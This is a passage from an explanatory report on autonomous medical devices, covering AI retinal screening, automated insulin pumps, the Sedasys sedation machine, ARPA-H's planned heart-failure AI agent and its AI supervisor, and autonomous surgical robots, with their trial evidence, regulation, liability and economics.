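The software misses 26 people and sends 74 to a specialist unnecessarily. About 70% of its referrals are correct, and about 97% of the people it clears are free of more than mild disease. These percentages depend on how common the disease is. If only 10% of the patients had it, the software would miss 13 and refer 84 unnecessarily, and about half of its referrals would be unnecessary.

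Whether 26 misses are acceptable depends on how many cases would be missed without the software. If only half of these 1,000 patients went for eye examinations, about 100 of the 200 with the disease would go unexamined.

### Why a machine diagnosis was acceptable here

IDx-DR answers one question about one disease, and the FDA originally limited it to pictures from a single model of camera. Nearly all the information it needs is in those pictures, so a patient cannot mislead it by leaving out a symptom, as the woman on apixaban did when she renewed her blood thinner. Its results could also be compared with a reference standard that researchers had used for decades before the software existed. In Utah, the physicians who reviewed prescription renewals could compare the software's output only with each other's opinions.

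An error also has limited consequences. People with diabetes should have an eye examination every year anyway, so the FDA reasoned that a false referral would add no significant risk. Sending someone for an examination she is already due doesn't require weighing side effects against her wishes.

A missed case is more serious, but the FDA noted that retinopathy progresses slowly and that later screenings would provide more chances to find it. Later screenings help less if the software repeats its mistakes. If its errors were independent from year to year, it would miss only about three of the 26 again at the next screening. But in a separate test that put 24 people through the whole procedure ten times each, 23 got the same answer every time, so a second test on an unchanged eye would probably repeat the mistake.

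Repeat screening helps mainly because the disease becomes easier to see as it gets worse. In the trial, the software caught everyone at severity level 43 or above, including all 16 people with the most advanced form. It did less well with swelling at the very centre of the retina, missing three of the 19 people in whom the thickness scan found it.

The FDA also expected annual eye examinations to detect retinopathy in some of the patients the software missed. That is a weak safeguard, because the main reason for putting the software in primary care is that so many patients skip this examination.

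### Who is liable and who pays

Digital Diagnostics accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians who use its software, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, calls innovative but exceptional. The arrangement makes sense for a system that works without a doctor, because the maker can test and correct the software, while a family doctor usually can't tell whether it has read a retina correctly. It also largely avoids leaving no one responsible for the software's mistakes. A doctor who received a referral result and never told the patient would presumably still be responsible for that failure.

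The AMA argues more strongly than any other association for physician control of prescribing, but in 2021 it added billing code 92229, which lets clinics charge for a diagnosis that AI makes from retinal pictures without a physician. Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for Teleophthalmology for Remote Diabetic Eye Screening* explains that the existing code, 92228, requires a physician or another qualified professional to interpret the pictures.

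Few clinics have used this software. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) reports that clinics billed the code for it 3,440 times in 154,136 diabetic eye imaging visits between 2021 and 2023, or about 2%, and that the code pays only around $40. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of nearly 16 million privately insured adults, found 14,133 uses of paid AI software of all kinds from 2018 to 2023, three-quarters of them for a heart scan. The maker of IDx-DR says that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but that count doesn't measure how often they use it. The billing figures end in 2023, so use may have grown since.

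### Later authorisations

The FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, in August 2020, according to Innolitics. In 2024 it cleared AEYE-DS for use with a handheld camera, which could help with home visits and in clinics with little space. Its maker reported a sensitivity of 92–93% and a result for more than 99% of patients, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*. The FDA has since cleared iPredict-DR, according to Fierce Biotech's *IHealthScreen nabs FDA nod for AI-backed dx to spot mild diabetic retinopathy*. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union* found that 13 autonomous or semi-autonomous systems for retinopathy had safety certification in the EU by October 2025.

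Autonomous diagnosis has also reached breast screening. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports a mammogram, a breast X-ray, as normal without a radiologist reading it. The software may do this only when the mammogram is clearly normal, and radiologists read the others. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes the certification as a world first.

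A miss could be worse in breast screening than in retinal screening, because a cancer may spread before the next appointment. Vara relies on continuous monitoring of each clinic. If the rate of detected cancers, the rate of patients called back or another signal moves outside set limits, the clinic's radiologists go back to reading everything. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the system immediately.

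### Other eye diseases

An eye specialist checking for retinopathy may also notice glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, or age-related damage to the central retina. IDx-DR does not check for either. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma. The software referred five of them, all for retinopathy. Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that about two of the other six had some form of glaucoma.

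The gap may be wider in ordinary practice. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) tested a different program, RetinaLyze, on 183 Danish patients who then saw specialists. The specialists noted something other than retinopathy in 96 patients, although many of these findings were only possible early signs.

The maker's main reply is that IDx-DR was never meant to replace a full eye examination, and its label warns that patients still need one for glaucoma. That is a fair answer for patients who would otherwise have had no eye test, but it is less convincing for someone who used to see a specialist every year and takes "negative" to mean that her eyes are healthy. FDA's *TPLC*, a database of product records, lists one adverse event report for this type of software in 2025, and the report mentions glaucoma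 and raised eye pressure. A single report doesn't prove that the software was at fault, but a low count is not very reassuring either, because patients whose disease was missed may not know there is anything to report.

### New clinics and new patients

Only 1.6% of the people in the US trial were Asian. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex on accuracy, and argued that the signs of retinopathy look the same in everyone. A trial of this size could still miss differences in small groups.

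Image quality has caused more problems than race so far. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025), IDx-DR screened 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre without eye drops. It rejected the images of 25.5% of patients, and another 7.8% had missing or incomplete images. Sensitivity was 90.2% among patients who got a result but 52.7% among all patients.

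The lower figure counts every patient without a result as a miss, although in practice these patients would go to a specialist. Of the 313 people with more than mild retinopathy, the software detected 165, gave no result for 130 and wrongly cleared 18. About 94% would therefore have been referred. Specialists would still need to examine 900 of the 1,716 patients. Eye drops would probably have reduced that number, because almost a quarter of patients in the US trial needed them to get a result.

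Software that never rejects a picture can be more dangerous than software that does. In the Danish study, RetinaLyze rejected no pictures, although human experts judged 18.6% of them too poor to grade. Its sensitivity was 73.7% on all pictures and 80% without the poor ones, but both figures are uncertain because so few eyes had retinopathy.

### After the referral

A correct referral can save a patient's sight only if the patient attends the appointment. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a 2025 review, describes a randomised trial in Rwanda of 275 patients who needed a referral. Some were told immediately by AI, and the rest waited for a human to grade their images. Of those told immediately, 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% of those who waited, a barely statistically significant difference. At those rates, about 90 of the 174 correctly referred patients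 in the example above would see a specialist after an immediate result, and 69 after a delayed one.

American results are similar, though attendance was lower. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, includes a US study in which IDx-DR assisted human graders. Within three months, 35.5% of patients had attended follow-up, compared with 12% when humans graded alone. The patients were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. According to *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, the usual explanation for better attendance is that an immediate result lets staff explain the referral while the patient is still in the room. Staff could also book the appointment then.

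Unlike Utah's acne app, the retinal software starts no treatment. The federal rule for this type of device, in eCFR's *Title 21*, requires a label warning that the device provides "a screening diagnosis only" and does not treat the disease. Even after a correct positive result, the next step depends on the patient's condition. A patient with moderate retinopathy and no swelling may only need more frequent checks, while one with advanced disease needs a specialist's evaluation at once. The specialist examines the eye again and discusses with the patient whether to use a laser, inject a drug into the eye or wait.

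## Machines that adjust doses: insulin pumps and sedation

Unlike retinal screening software, an automated insulin pump treats its user. Many times a day it delivers a drug that can kill in overdose, and no clinician approves the individual doses. The pump works in a *closed loop*, which means it repeatedly measures the patient and adjusts its own output without a person taking part in each cycle. Sedasys, a machine that sedated patients for endoscopy, worked partly in the same way. In both cases a clinician had already chosen the drug. Automated pumps are now standard treatment for type 1 diabetes, but the maker of Sedasys gave up on it in 2016.

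### What the clinician sets and what the pump changes

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, so they have to take it for life. An overdose can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death. Getting too little damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and getting none can within hours cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

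Engineers have worked on automating insulin since the 1960s, according to *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*. Early products only stopped the flow when glucose was low. Current systems repeat three steps, typically every five minutes:

1. A sensor with a thin filament under the skin estimates the glucose level.
2. An algorithm on the pump or a phone predicts where glucose is heading, based on recent readings and doses.
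3. The pump raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin.

The clinician diagnoses the diabetes, prescribes the insulin and usually enters the starting settings. These include the background flow (the *basal rate*), how much insulin the patient needs for a given amount of carbohydrate, and how far one unit lowers glucose. The pump then delivers more or less than the basal rate as glucose changes. Most systems on sale are *hybrid* closed loops, in which the user must still enter meals. Some systems need fewer settings. The iLet pump, which the FDA cleared in 2023, starts from the patient's weight and then calculates the doses itself.

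Suppose a woman's glucose is 220 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), her target is 120, and one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 50. A simple correction dose would be

(220 − 120) / 50 = 2 units

This is an illustration, not any manufacturer's algorithm. A real system would also subtract insulin still active from earlier doses, so with half a unit active, it would give 1.5 units.

The figure of 50 is an estimate, and the real effect of a unit changes with exercise, illness and hormones. If the woman has just been for a long run and one unit now lowers her glucose by 100, two units would take her down to 20, which could kill her. Closed loops reduce this danger by giving less insulin at once and measuring again. Control-IQ, a widely used algorithm, gives 60% of the automatic correction it calculates and then waits at least an hour before giving another. At 60%, the woman would get 1.2 units,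 and her glucose would fall only to 100 after the run.

Pumps also have upper limits on the background flow of insulin and on single doses. If the flow stays at its maximum for a long time, some systems sound an alarm and leave automatic mode, because the tube may have come out. When the algorithm predicts low glucose, the pump reduces or suspends insulin. It cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so the user may still have to eat some sugar.

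If the sensor stops sending readings, the pump usually returns to the programmed basal rate after a short wait and alerts the user, who then has to do a fingertip blood test. A wrong reading is more dangerous than a missing one because the pump keeps dosing from it, giving too much insulin if the reading is falsely high and too little if it is falsely low. In November 2025 Abbott warned that about three million of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors might read too low. It had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide possibly connected with the fault. Many people use these sensors without an automated pump, so the figures don't measure the risk of closed loops.

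The user can override or remove the pump whenever she is awake. Her claim is mainly against the maker if the algorithm or sensor is defective, and against the clinician if the clinician entered a careless setting.

This degree of autonomy was probably easier to accept because doctors had never approved each dose of insulin. Patients or their parents calculated the doses several times a day, and the pump mostly took over that work.

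### Trials, and the problem of meals

The International Diabetes Closed Loop (iDCL) trial did the most to establish Control-IQ. Brown and colleagues, who reported it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019, randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 and over with type 1 diabetes to the closed loop or to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. Over six months, the closed-loop group's time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at about 59%. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day. The closed-loop group also spent slightly less time with low glucose. Nobody in either group had severe low glucose, but one person on the closed loop developed ketoacidosis after the pump's tubing failed.

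By 2025, the American Diabetes Association's guidelines recommended automated delivery as the preferred way to give insulin to people with type 1 diabetes who can use the device. Its use in type 2 diabetes is also growing. In a 13-week trial that Kudva and colleagues published in 2025, 319 adults with type 2 diabetes who took insulin either switched to an automated pump or kept their usual method. Average HbA1c, a measure of glucose over the previous few months, fell by 0.9 percentage points with the pump and 0.3 points without it.

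Meals are the main obstacle to automating the rest of insulin dosing. Insulin under the skin takes about an hour to reach its full effect, whereas a slice of bread can raise glucose within 15 minutes, so a system that responds only after glucose rises is always late. Relying on users to enter their carbohydrates also causes errors, because they often misjudge the amount or forget to enter it.

Some systems can now adjust insulin without meal entries. *Fully closed-loop systems*, a 2026 article, describes a study of 16 adolescents with type 1 diabetes at a residential camp. In random order, each spent three days entering the exact carbohydrate in each meal, three days describing meals only roughly and three days entering nothing. Glucose was in range about 80–83% of the time under all three methods. The system was a locked version of software that people with diabetes had developed and shared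 openly. However, each method was tested for only three days in the sheltered setting of a camp, and the study was too small to detect modest differences.

The evidence is stronger in type 2 diabetes, where most patients still make some insulin and a late dose is less dangerous. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reviews two trials of a fully closed loop from Cambridge. In the first, 26 adults on dialysis used the system for 20 days and conventional treatment for another 20. Their glucose was in range 52.8% of the time with the loop and 37.7% without it. One person had severe low glucose during the closed-loop period, while the algorithm wasn't running. In the second trial, with two eight-week periods, time in range was about 66% with the loop and 32% without it.

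These gains are large, but the patients' glucose was poorly controlled at the start, and those on dialysis still spent nearly half their time outside the target range. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* is the protocol for COYOTE, a longer trial designed to enrol 244 adults with type 2 diabetes for 26 weeks, with HbA1c as the main outcome.

### How Sedasys gave propofol

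Propofol is an anaesthetic that works within about a minute and wears off quickly. A moderate dose leaves a patient drowsy but able to respond, while a somewhat larger one causes general anaesthesia, in which the patient may stop breathing. Because of this risk and the lack of an antidote, the drug's US label restricts its administration to people trained in general anaesthesia. The Sedasys machine, from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon Endo-Surgery, was meant to let a gastroenterologist and a nurse give propofol safely without that training.

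According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013), the machine tracked blood oxygen, heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and responsiveness. To test responsiveness, it played a spoken prompt, vibrated a handset and timed how long the patient took to squeeze it. A slow response limited how far the staff could raise the dose.

Suppose a doctor chose a propofol rate of 50 micrograms per kilogram per minute for a man weighing 80 kg, which is 4 mg a minute. Sedasys calculated a loading dose from his weight and the chosen rate, gave it over three minutes and then continued at 4 mg a minute. The doctor could not start him above 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, or 6 mg a minute, and had to wait three minutes between increases. The machine gave no propofol unless oxygen was available.

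| What Sedasys detected | What it did | What the staff had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen below 96% | Raised the flow of oxygen | Nothing |
| Oxygen down to 92%, or breathing slowing (yellow alarm) | Paused propofol, then restarted at a lower rate when the alarm cleared | Check the patient |
| Very low oxygen, or no breathing (red alarm) | Stopped propofol | Treat the patient and restart the drug by hand |
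| Abnormal blood pressure or heart rate (red alarm) | Sounded the alarm but left the dose alone | Find the cause and decide what to do |

The sedation system's designers left the doctor to respond to changes in blood pressure because a sudden fall may be a fainting reflex, and reducing the propofol may be the wrong response to that.

After the loading dose, Sedasys could reduce or stop the drug by itself, but only a person could increase it. An insulin pump can also raise the dose by itself. Staff could bypass most of Sedasys's safeguards with a button that gave an extra dose of 0.25 mg per kilogram, or 20 mg for this man. The button's only firm limit was a 90-second wait between doses. If a doctor pressed it while the patient wasn't breathing, the machine displayed a warning but still gave the drug. In the main trial, staff used the button in 77% of colonoscopies, and these extra doses made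 up 27% of the propofol.

### The trial and the FDA's refusal

The company tested Sedasys in 2007 on 1,000 patients at eight US sites. Half received propofol from the machine, and the others received the usual combination of a sedative and an opioid from a nurse. The main outcome combined how far and for how long each patient's blood oxygen fell below 90%. Staying five points below that threshold for 20 seconds, for example, would score 100.

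Among colonoscopy patients, the average oxygen score was 17.8 with Sedasys and 98.8 with usual care. Oxygen fell below the threshold for more than 15 seconds in 5% of Sedasys patients and 15% of those given usual care. Sedasys patients recovered in 2.7 minutes, compared with 6.3 minutes for usual care. In upper endoscopy, where the doctor passes the scope down the throat, the difference in oxygen scores was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

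The trial's two groups received different sets of drugs, given in different ways. Patients typically recover quickly from propofol whoever gives it, so the results cannot separate the machine's effect from the drug's. Comparing the machine with an anaesthesiologist giving propofol would have shown more about the machine itself, but less about how it compared with what most of these clinics were doing at the time.

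Worryingly, 12 of the 496 Sedasys patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of the 504 patients on usual care. Chance could explain a difference of this size, but the Sedasys patients received propofol, which has no antidote, unlike the drugs used in usual care.

In May 2009, an advisory panel voted 8–2 to recommend approving Sedasys with conditions. The FDA rejected it anyway, as AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reported, and the company appealed. The FDA said that the cases of deep sedation weighed against letting a wider group of professionals give propofol. It also said that nobody had tested the company's proposed training in a clinical study and that extra training in managing the airway would not be enough. The company dropped its appeal in December 2011 when the agency agreed to review the device again, according to FDAnews'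 *Ethicon Drops Sedasys PMA Appeal As FDA Agrees to “Expeditious” Review* (2011).

The FDA approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013, with conditions. The patient had to be an adult who was healthy or had only mild disease. One trained team member had to watch the patient and manage the sedation, with no other duties during the procedure. An anaesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available.

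The company could have had the last condition lifted by completing two studies. One would enrol 866 patients to check whether staff responded to every alarm, and a single confirmed failure to respond would keep the condition in place. The other would enrol 7,430 patients to show that an anaesthesia professional had to rescue no more than one in 1,000. The alarm study ended after 51 patients, according to the trial record, Ethicon's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*.

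### Why Sedasys failed

Ethicon withdrew Sedasys in March 2016, citing its investment priorities and denying that safety was a factor. Gapinski (2016), reporting for an outpatient surgery magazine, found a convincing economic explanation. Sedasys supplies cost $150–200 per case, compared with $600–2,000 for an anaesthesia professional. But the professional usually billed the insurer separately, while the clinic and gastroenterologist had to cover Sedasys from their fixed payment for the whole procedure. Over 1,000 procedures, the clinic would have paid $150,000–200,000 for supplies and up to $200,000 for the machine, while insurers could have saved $600,000 or more. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California first used Sedasys for every eligible colonoscopy patient, but the extra cost and set-up time led it to limit use to patients who were hard to sedate.

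Anaesthesiologists opposed Sedasys from early on. The American Society of Anesthesiologists objected to the lack of safety data and to the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*. A US government case summary, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, lists the society's opposition under a lack of market demand. Its members stood to lose income, but their objections were close to the FDA's. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who had chaired the society's review of Sedasys, told Gapinski that he was disappointed by the withdrawal.

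The evidence on safety in practice is mixed. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures and reported better efficiency and patient satisfaction. But ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* lists a Class 1 recall, the FDA's most serious category, in May 2015. A recall may only mean a correction to the machine, and the listing does not link it to the withdrawal ten months later.

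Sedasys seems to have ended for economic reasons, but the safety findings had already weakened the business. A clinic saves much less by sedating patients without an anaesthesia professional if it must still keep one on site. Restricting the machine to fairly healthy patients also left expensive equipment idle for much of the day.

Liability may also have deterred clinics. William Landess, a nurse anaesthetist and lawyer, suspected that most facilities did not want the liability that came with Sedasys. Because Sedasys had full FDA approval, its maker could have relied on *Riegel v. Medtronic*. Patients harmed by over-sedation would then probably have had to seek compensation mainly from the clinic and its staff.

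### Automated anaesthesia since Sedasys

AsisTIVA, a machine made by Nihon Kohden, controls propofol, the painkiller remifentanil and a muscle relaxant during general anaesthesia. It is now on sale in Japan, where anaesthesiologists are scarce outside the cities. The machine adjusts propofol and remifentanil to keep an index of brain activity at 45, on a scale from 100 (fully awake) to 0. It adjusts the muscle relaxant according to how the patient's muscles respond to small electrical pulses.

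Japan's regulator, the PMDA, reviewed a trial of 123 patients at five hospitals. According to its *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022), sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation were all at an appropriate level for 87% of the operating time with the software, compared with 65% when anaesthesiologists worked in the conventional way. Software that constantly adjusts doses to reach target monitor readings should do well on a score that depends on such readings, so the result is good evidence of steadier control but doesn't show that patients were healthier. Waking times were similar in the two groups.

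The approval requires a trained anaesthesiologist to watch the patient and take over by hand if necessary. The maker had applied under the name "Robotic Anesthesia Software". The PMDA worried that this name might suggest the software could replace anaesthesiologists, and the final name was "Syringe Pump Control Software for Assisting Total Intravenous Anesthesia".

AsisTIVA came to market in July 2023, according to AMED, the Japanese agency that funded its development. Minote, Kakuta and Tanaka (2025) reported its first use at Tokushima University. They named three universities certified to use it and called it the only automated programme to have become practical and commercially viable. Researchers have since combined it with automatic fluid infusion in a randomised trial of 79 patients (*The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*).

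Automation does not always improve control. In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, a trial in burn surgery, the depth of anaesthesia was on target 37% of the time with an automatic system and 43% with standard practice. The difference was not statistically significant, and patients in both groups were too deeply anaesthetised about half the time.

American hospitals can now use *end-tidal control*, in which the anaesthesiologist sets a target for anaesthetic gas in the patient's breath and the machine adjusts the supply to reach it. TopMedTalk's *ANESTHESIOLOGY® 2026* explains that the automation switches off when conditions become unsafe. The FDA has still not approved *target-controlled infusion*, which is common in other countries. In this method, a pump calculates how fast to inject a drug to reach a chosen concentration in the body, usually by using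 a mathematical model instead of measuring the concentration. These machines help an anaesthesiologist who is already in the room, so they threaten the profession less than Sedasys did. They also don't need an exception to the rule about who may give propofol.

### Choosing a drug and adjusting it

For both the insulin pump and Sedasys, a clinician decided that the patient needed the drug and set a treatment goal, and the machine varied the dose within limits. In terms of meaningful human control, a person supplied the reasons for treatment, and the machine followed a measurement that stood in for those reasons. This works best when the measurement reflects those reasons well and the machine can correct a poor dose before it does lasting harm. Glucose readings arrive every few minutes, and propofol wears off within minutes of stopping, although the patient may need help to breathe in the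 meantime.

Adjusting a dose can still require clinical judgement. Propofol produces sedation at lower doses and general anaesthesia at higher ones, so a machine with no upper dose limit could in effect change the treatment from one to the other. A fall in blood pressure may have several causes, and with Sedasys the doctor judged which one was responsible.

Utah's refill software keeps the dose the same but has to determine whether the drug still suits the patient. This question rarely arises with insulin pumps for type 1 diabetes, because the patient will always need insulin.

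### The ARPA-H programme for heart failure

The distinction is much weaker in a US programme called ADVOCATE, run by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research. The programme aims to develop an AI agent that manages heart disease between appointments, using medical records, conversations with the patient and data from wearable devices. The agent would autonomously manage prescription orders and change existing prescriptions for conditions such as heart failure and high blood pressure, according to ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026). The document, a call for proposals, also lists new prescriptions among the agent's possible actions. A cardiologist or family doctor would "prescribe" the agent to the patient.

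Prescribing for heart failure involves more than adjusting a dose. Standard treatment for patients with a weakened heart combines four classes of drug, which the American College of Cardiology's *Health Equity in HF* (2026) calls "four pillars". One class relaxes the blood vessels, another slows the heart, a third blocks the hormone aldosterone, and the fourth is SGLT2 inhibitors, which doctors first used for diabetes.

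Suppose a man of 70 takes drugs from the first two classes. He is still short of breath, and his blood pressure is 98/60. The agent could add a drug from the third class, but combined with his current tablets it may raise his potassium enough to disturb his heartbeat. It could add an SGLT2 inhibitor, which makes him pass more urine and carries a risk of genital infections. It could also reduce something he already takes to make room for a new drug. Even if each of the four classes has only four settings (none, low, medium and full dose), there are 256 combinations, whereas an insulin pump varies the amount of one drug.

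Feedback is also slower. The wearable data that ARPA-H asks for include weight, blood pressure and heart tracings, but measuring potassium normally requires a blood test, often a week or two after a change in treatment. The main benefit of these drugs is a lower risk of death and hospital admission, which no sensor can measure in one patient. The man's wishes also matter, since he may prefer some breathlessness to getting up several times a night.

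A detailed protocol could make the task more like dose adjustment. Nurse practitioners already add and increase heart failure drugs under protocols, according to the American College of Cardiology. If cardiologists specified which drug comes next, each dose increase and the potassium level at which to stop, the software would have few choices left to make. UpDoc, which already has FDA clearance for a narrower product, is one of three companies with contracts to build the agent. According to ARPA-H, UpDoc's design separates conversation from clinical authority, and rules written by clinicians check every proposed action against approved protocols before it takes effect. However, the agency also wants agents that use generative AI to reason about the details of each patient's condition. Protocols can settle fewer decisions in advance as agents rely more on that reasoning to choose between drugs.

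ARPA-H plans to have a second AI monitor the first. Stanford University is building this supervisor, which would filter out unusual outputs, apply fixed rules and then use a more powerful model to audit the agent's decisions. It could work around the clock and check far more decisions than a doctor could. But if both systems depend on the same medical record and it lacks a new diagnosis, the supervisor may approve the agent's mistake.

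Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, expects the agent to do what a cardiologist could do over the phone, such as increasing a medicine. He told Fierce Healthcare (*The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*) that the FDA "cannot authorize an AI doctor" but can authorise a technology that improves outcomes in heart failure. This restricts the agent to one disease, a much looser limit than a single drug and a maximum dose. John Whyte of the AMA objected to autonomous AI providing heart care "without clear physician oversight".

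Current care also leaves many patients without the right treatment. According to the physician in the Los Angeles Times, nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, and only 1% of heart failure patients receive the recommended combination of drugs. Navarese (2026), in *Design and architecture of a generative AI supported nonphysician delivered model*, attributes much of the delay in treatment to the need for frequent clinic visits. An imperfect choice by software might be better for a patient than waiting months for the next drug.

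The programme has a budget of $62.7 million over four years, and ARPA-H may spend up to $33.7 million of it in the first. The companies must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their contracts. Kaiser Permanente, one of two organisations that will test the agents in practice, plans to run them first in shadow mode, in which the software runs alongside ordinary care without affecting it. It also plans to carry out randomised trials.

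## Surgical robots that carry out a plan the surgeon approved

Surgical robots that cut by themselves have a simpler task than an AI agent for heart failure, which would have to keep choosing between treatments as the patient's condition changed. The robot's task is simpler because a surgeon approves the whole plan before the first cut and supervises while the robot carries it out. Such robots are still rare, and most surgical robots move only when a surgeon moves them.

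### How many robots act by themselves

Lee and colleagues searched three FDA databases for surgical robots that the agency had cleared between 2015 and 2023. One researcher screened 37,981 records, and the team reviewed 6,445 reports in full and grouped those that described versions of the same machine. That left 49 robots:

- 42 (86%) at level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement;
- 4 (8%) at level 2, where the robot carries out a task that the surgeon has specified;
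- 3 (6%) at level 3, where the robot also proposes a plan for the individual patient;
- none at level 4 or 5.

The level 3 robots mill bone, take samples from the prostate and harvest hair follicles for transplants. The review left out radiotherapy machines because they make no incision. According to *Surgery 4.0*, some of these machines also treat patients by themselves, such as a robot that delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain while the clinician supervises. Hospitals therefore probably use more autonomous treatment than the count includes.

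Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data, including all three at level 3 and 13 of the 42 at level 1. For 44 of the robots, the maker only had to show that the robot was substantially equivalent to a device already on sale.

Since the review, the FDA has continued to clear such machines, including da Vinci 5 in March 2024 and HYDROS, the successor to the AquaBeam prostate robot, in August 2024. In March 2026 it cleared another version of TMINI, a handheld robot for knee surgery, according to Innolitics' *TSolution® One Total Knee Application* (2020). All three still need a surgeon to direct the operation.

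### Da Vinci and Mako: the surgeon moves the tool

*Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* explains that da Vinci, a teleoperated robot for keyhole surgery, cannot act without the surgeon's input. It can compensate for the surgeon's hand tremor, but it has no plan of its own for removing a gallbladder or a prostate.

Da Vinci 5 gives the surgeon more information but leaves the surgeon in control. In September 2026 its maker, Intuitive, announced European clearance for instruments that let the surgeon feel pushing and pulling forces through the controls (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*). Intuitive also says the system has more than 10,000 times the computing power of the earlier da Vinci Xi. This could support more AI functions, but their value needs separate evidence. Coste, Barbot and Chevalier,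 in *Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, examined ten surgeon-guided robots, including da Vinci Xi, and found very few studies of how well their AI worked. Most of those studies were preclinical or involved very few patients.

With Stryker's Mako, a robotic arm for hip and knee replacement, the surgeon also moves the tool, but the arm limits where it can go. The surgeon plans the operation on a CT scan, adjusts the plan and pins trackers to the patient's bones. During a knee replacement, the surgeon then pushes a saw that the arm holds. The saw moves freely inside the planned area, and the arm resists at the edge. A camera follows the trackers, so if the leg moves, the software moves the boundary with the bone. The surgeon can change the plan or switch to ordinary instruments at any time.

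Evidence on whether this kind of help benefits patients is mixed. *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty*, a 2026 review, describes a study of more than 16,000 matched patients in which 0.09% of those who had robot-assisted hip replacements returned to hospital with a dislocated hip, compared with 0.39% after conventional surgery, a difference of three patients in every 1,000. Patients were not randomly assigned, so differences between surgeons or hospitals may explain part of the gap. In the *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty*, 93% of delegates agreed that robotic assistance does not significantly reduce dislocations. It places implants more precisely, but the best position for each patient remains uncertain.

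### ROBODOC and TSolution One: milling bone

Surgeons first used ROBODOC on a patient in 1992. It was designed to carve a cavity in the thigh bone that closely fitted a hip implant. The FDA cleared the knee version of its successor, TSolution One, in October 2019, according to Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019).

Suppose a woman of 66 with severe arthritis has agreed with her surgeon to have her knee replaced. The operation proceeds as follows:

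1. **Imaging.** She has a CT scan, and a planning workstation builds a three-dimensional model of her bones.
2. **Plan.** The surgeon chooses an implant and uses the software to work out where it should sit.
3. **Edits and approval.** The surgeon moves or rotates the implant on the model until satisfied, then approves the plan.
4. **Registration.** In the operating theatre, the surgeon exposes the joint, fixes the leg rigidly to the robot and touches points on the bone with a probe. The software matches these points to the CT model, and the surgeon checks the match.
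5. **Cutting.** The robot mills the bone along the planned path while the surgeon watches the cutter and a monitor.
6. **Stopping.** The surgeon can halt the robot from a handheld control. If the bone shifts too far, a motion sensor pauses the cutting, and the surgeon has to restore the registration before it continues.

The surgeon then fits the implant and checks how the joint moves. Under the approved plan, the cutter should remove only the bone marked on the model. But the plan does not protect muscles and ligaments in the cutter's path, so the surgeon has to hold them aside.

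This limitation may explain ROBODOC's worst results. In a trial that Honl and colleagues published in 2003, 154 patients were due to have a hip replacement either by hand or with ROBODOC. *Evidence for robots* reports that surgeons had to finish 18% of the robotic operations by hand because the system failed. That is about 13 of 74 patients. Of the 61 whose operations the robot completed, 11 (18%) later dislocated their hip, compared with 3 of the 80 patients (4%) in the manual group, according to *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*. Nine robotic patients (15%) needed revision surgery, compared with two (3%) in the manual group. The dislocation rate among all 74 would have been about 15% even if none of the 13 patients whose operations were finished by hand had a dislocation.

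The robot aligned the implants better and left patients' legs more equal in length, but this was little help to patients whose hips dislocated. Honl and colleagues blamed the dislocations on muscle damage during the robotic operations, which left the muscles unable to hold the joint in place.

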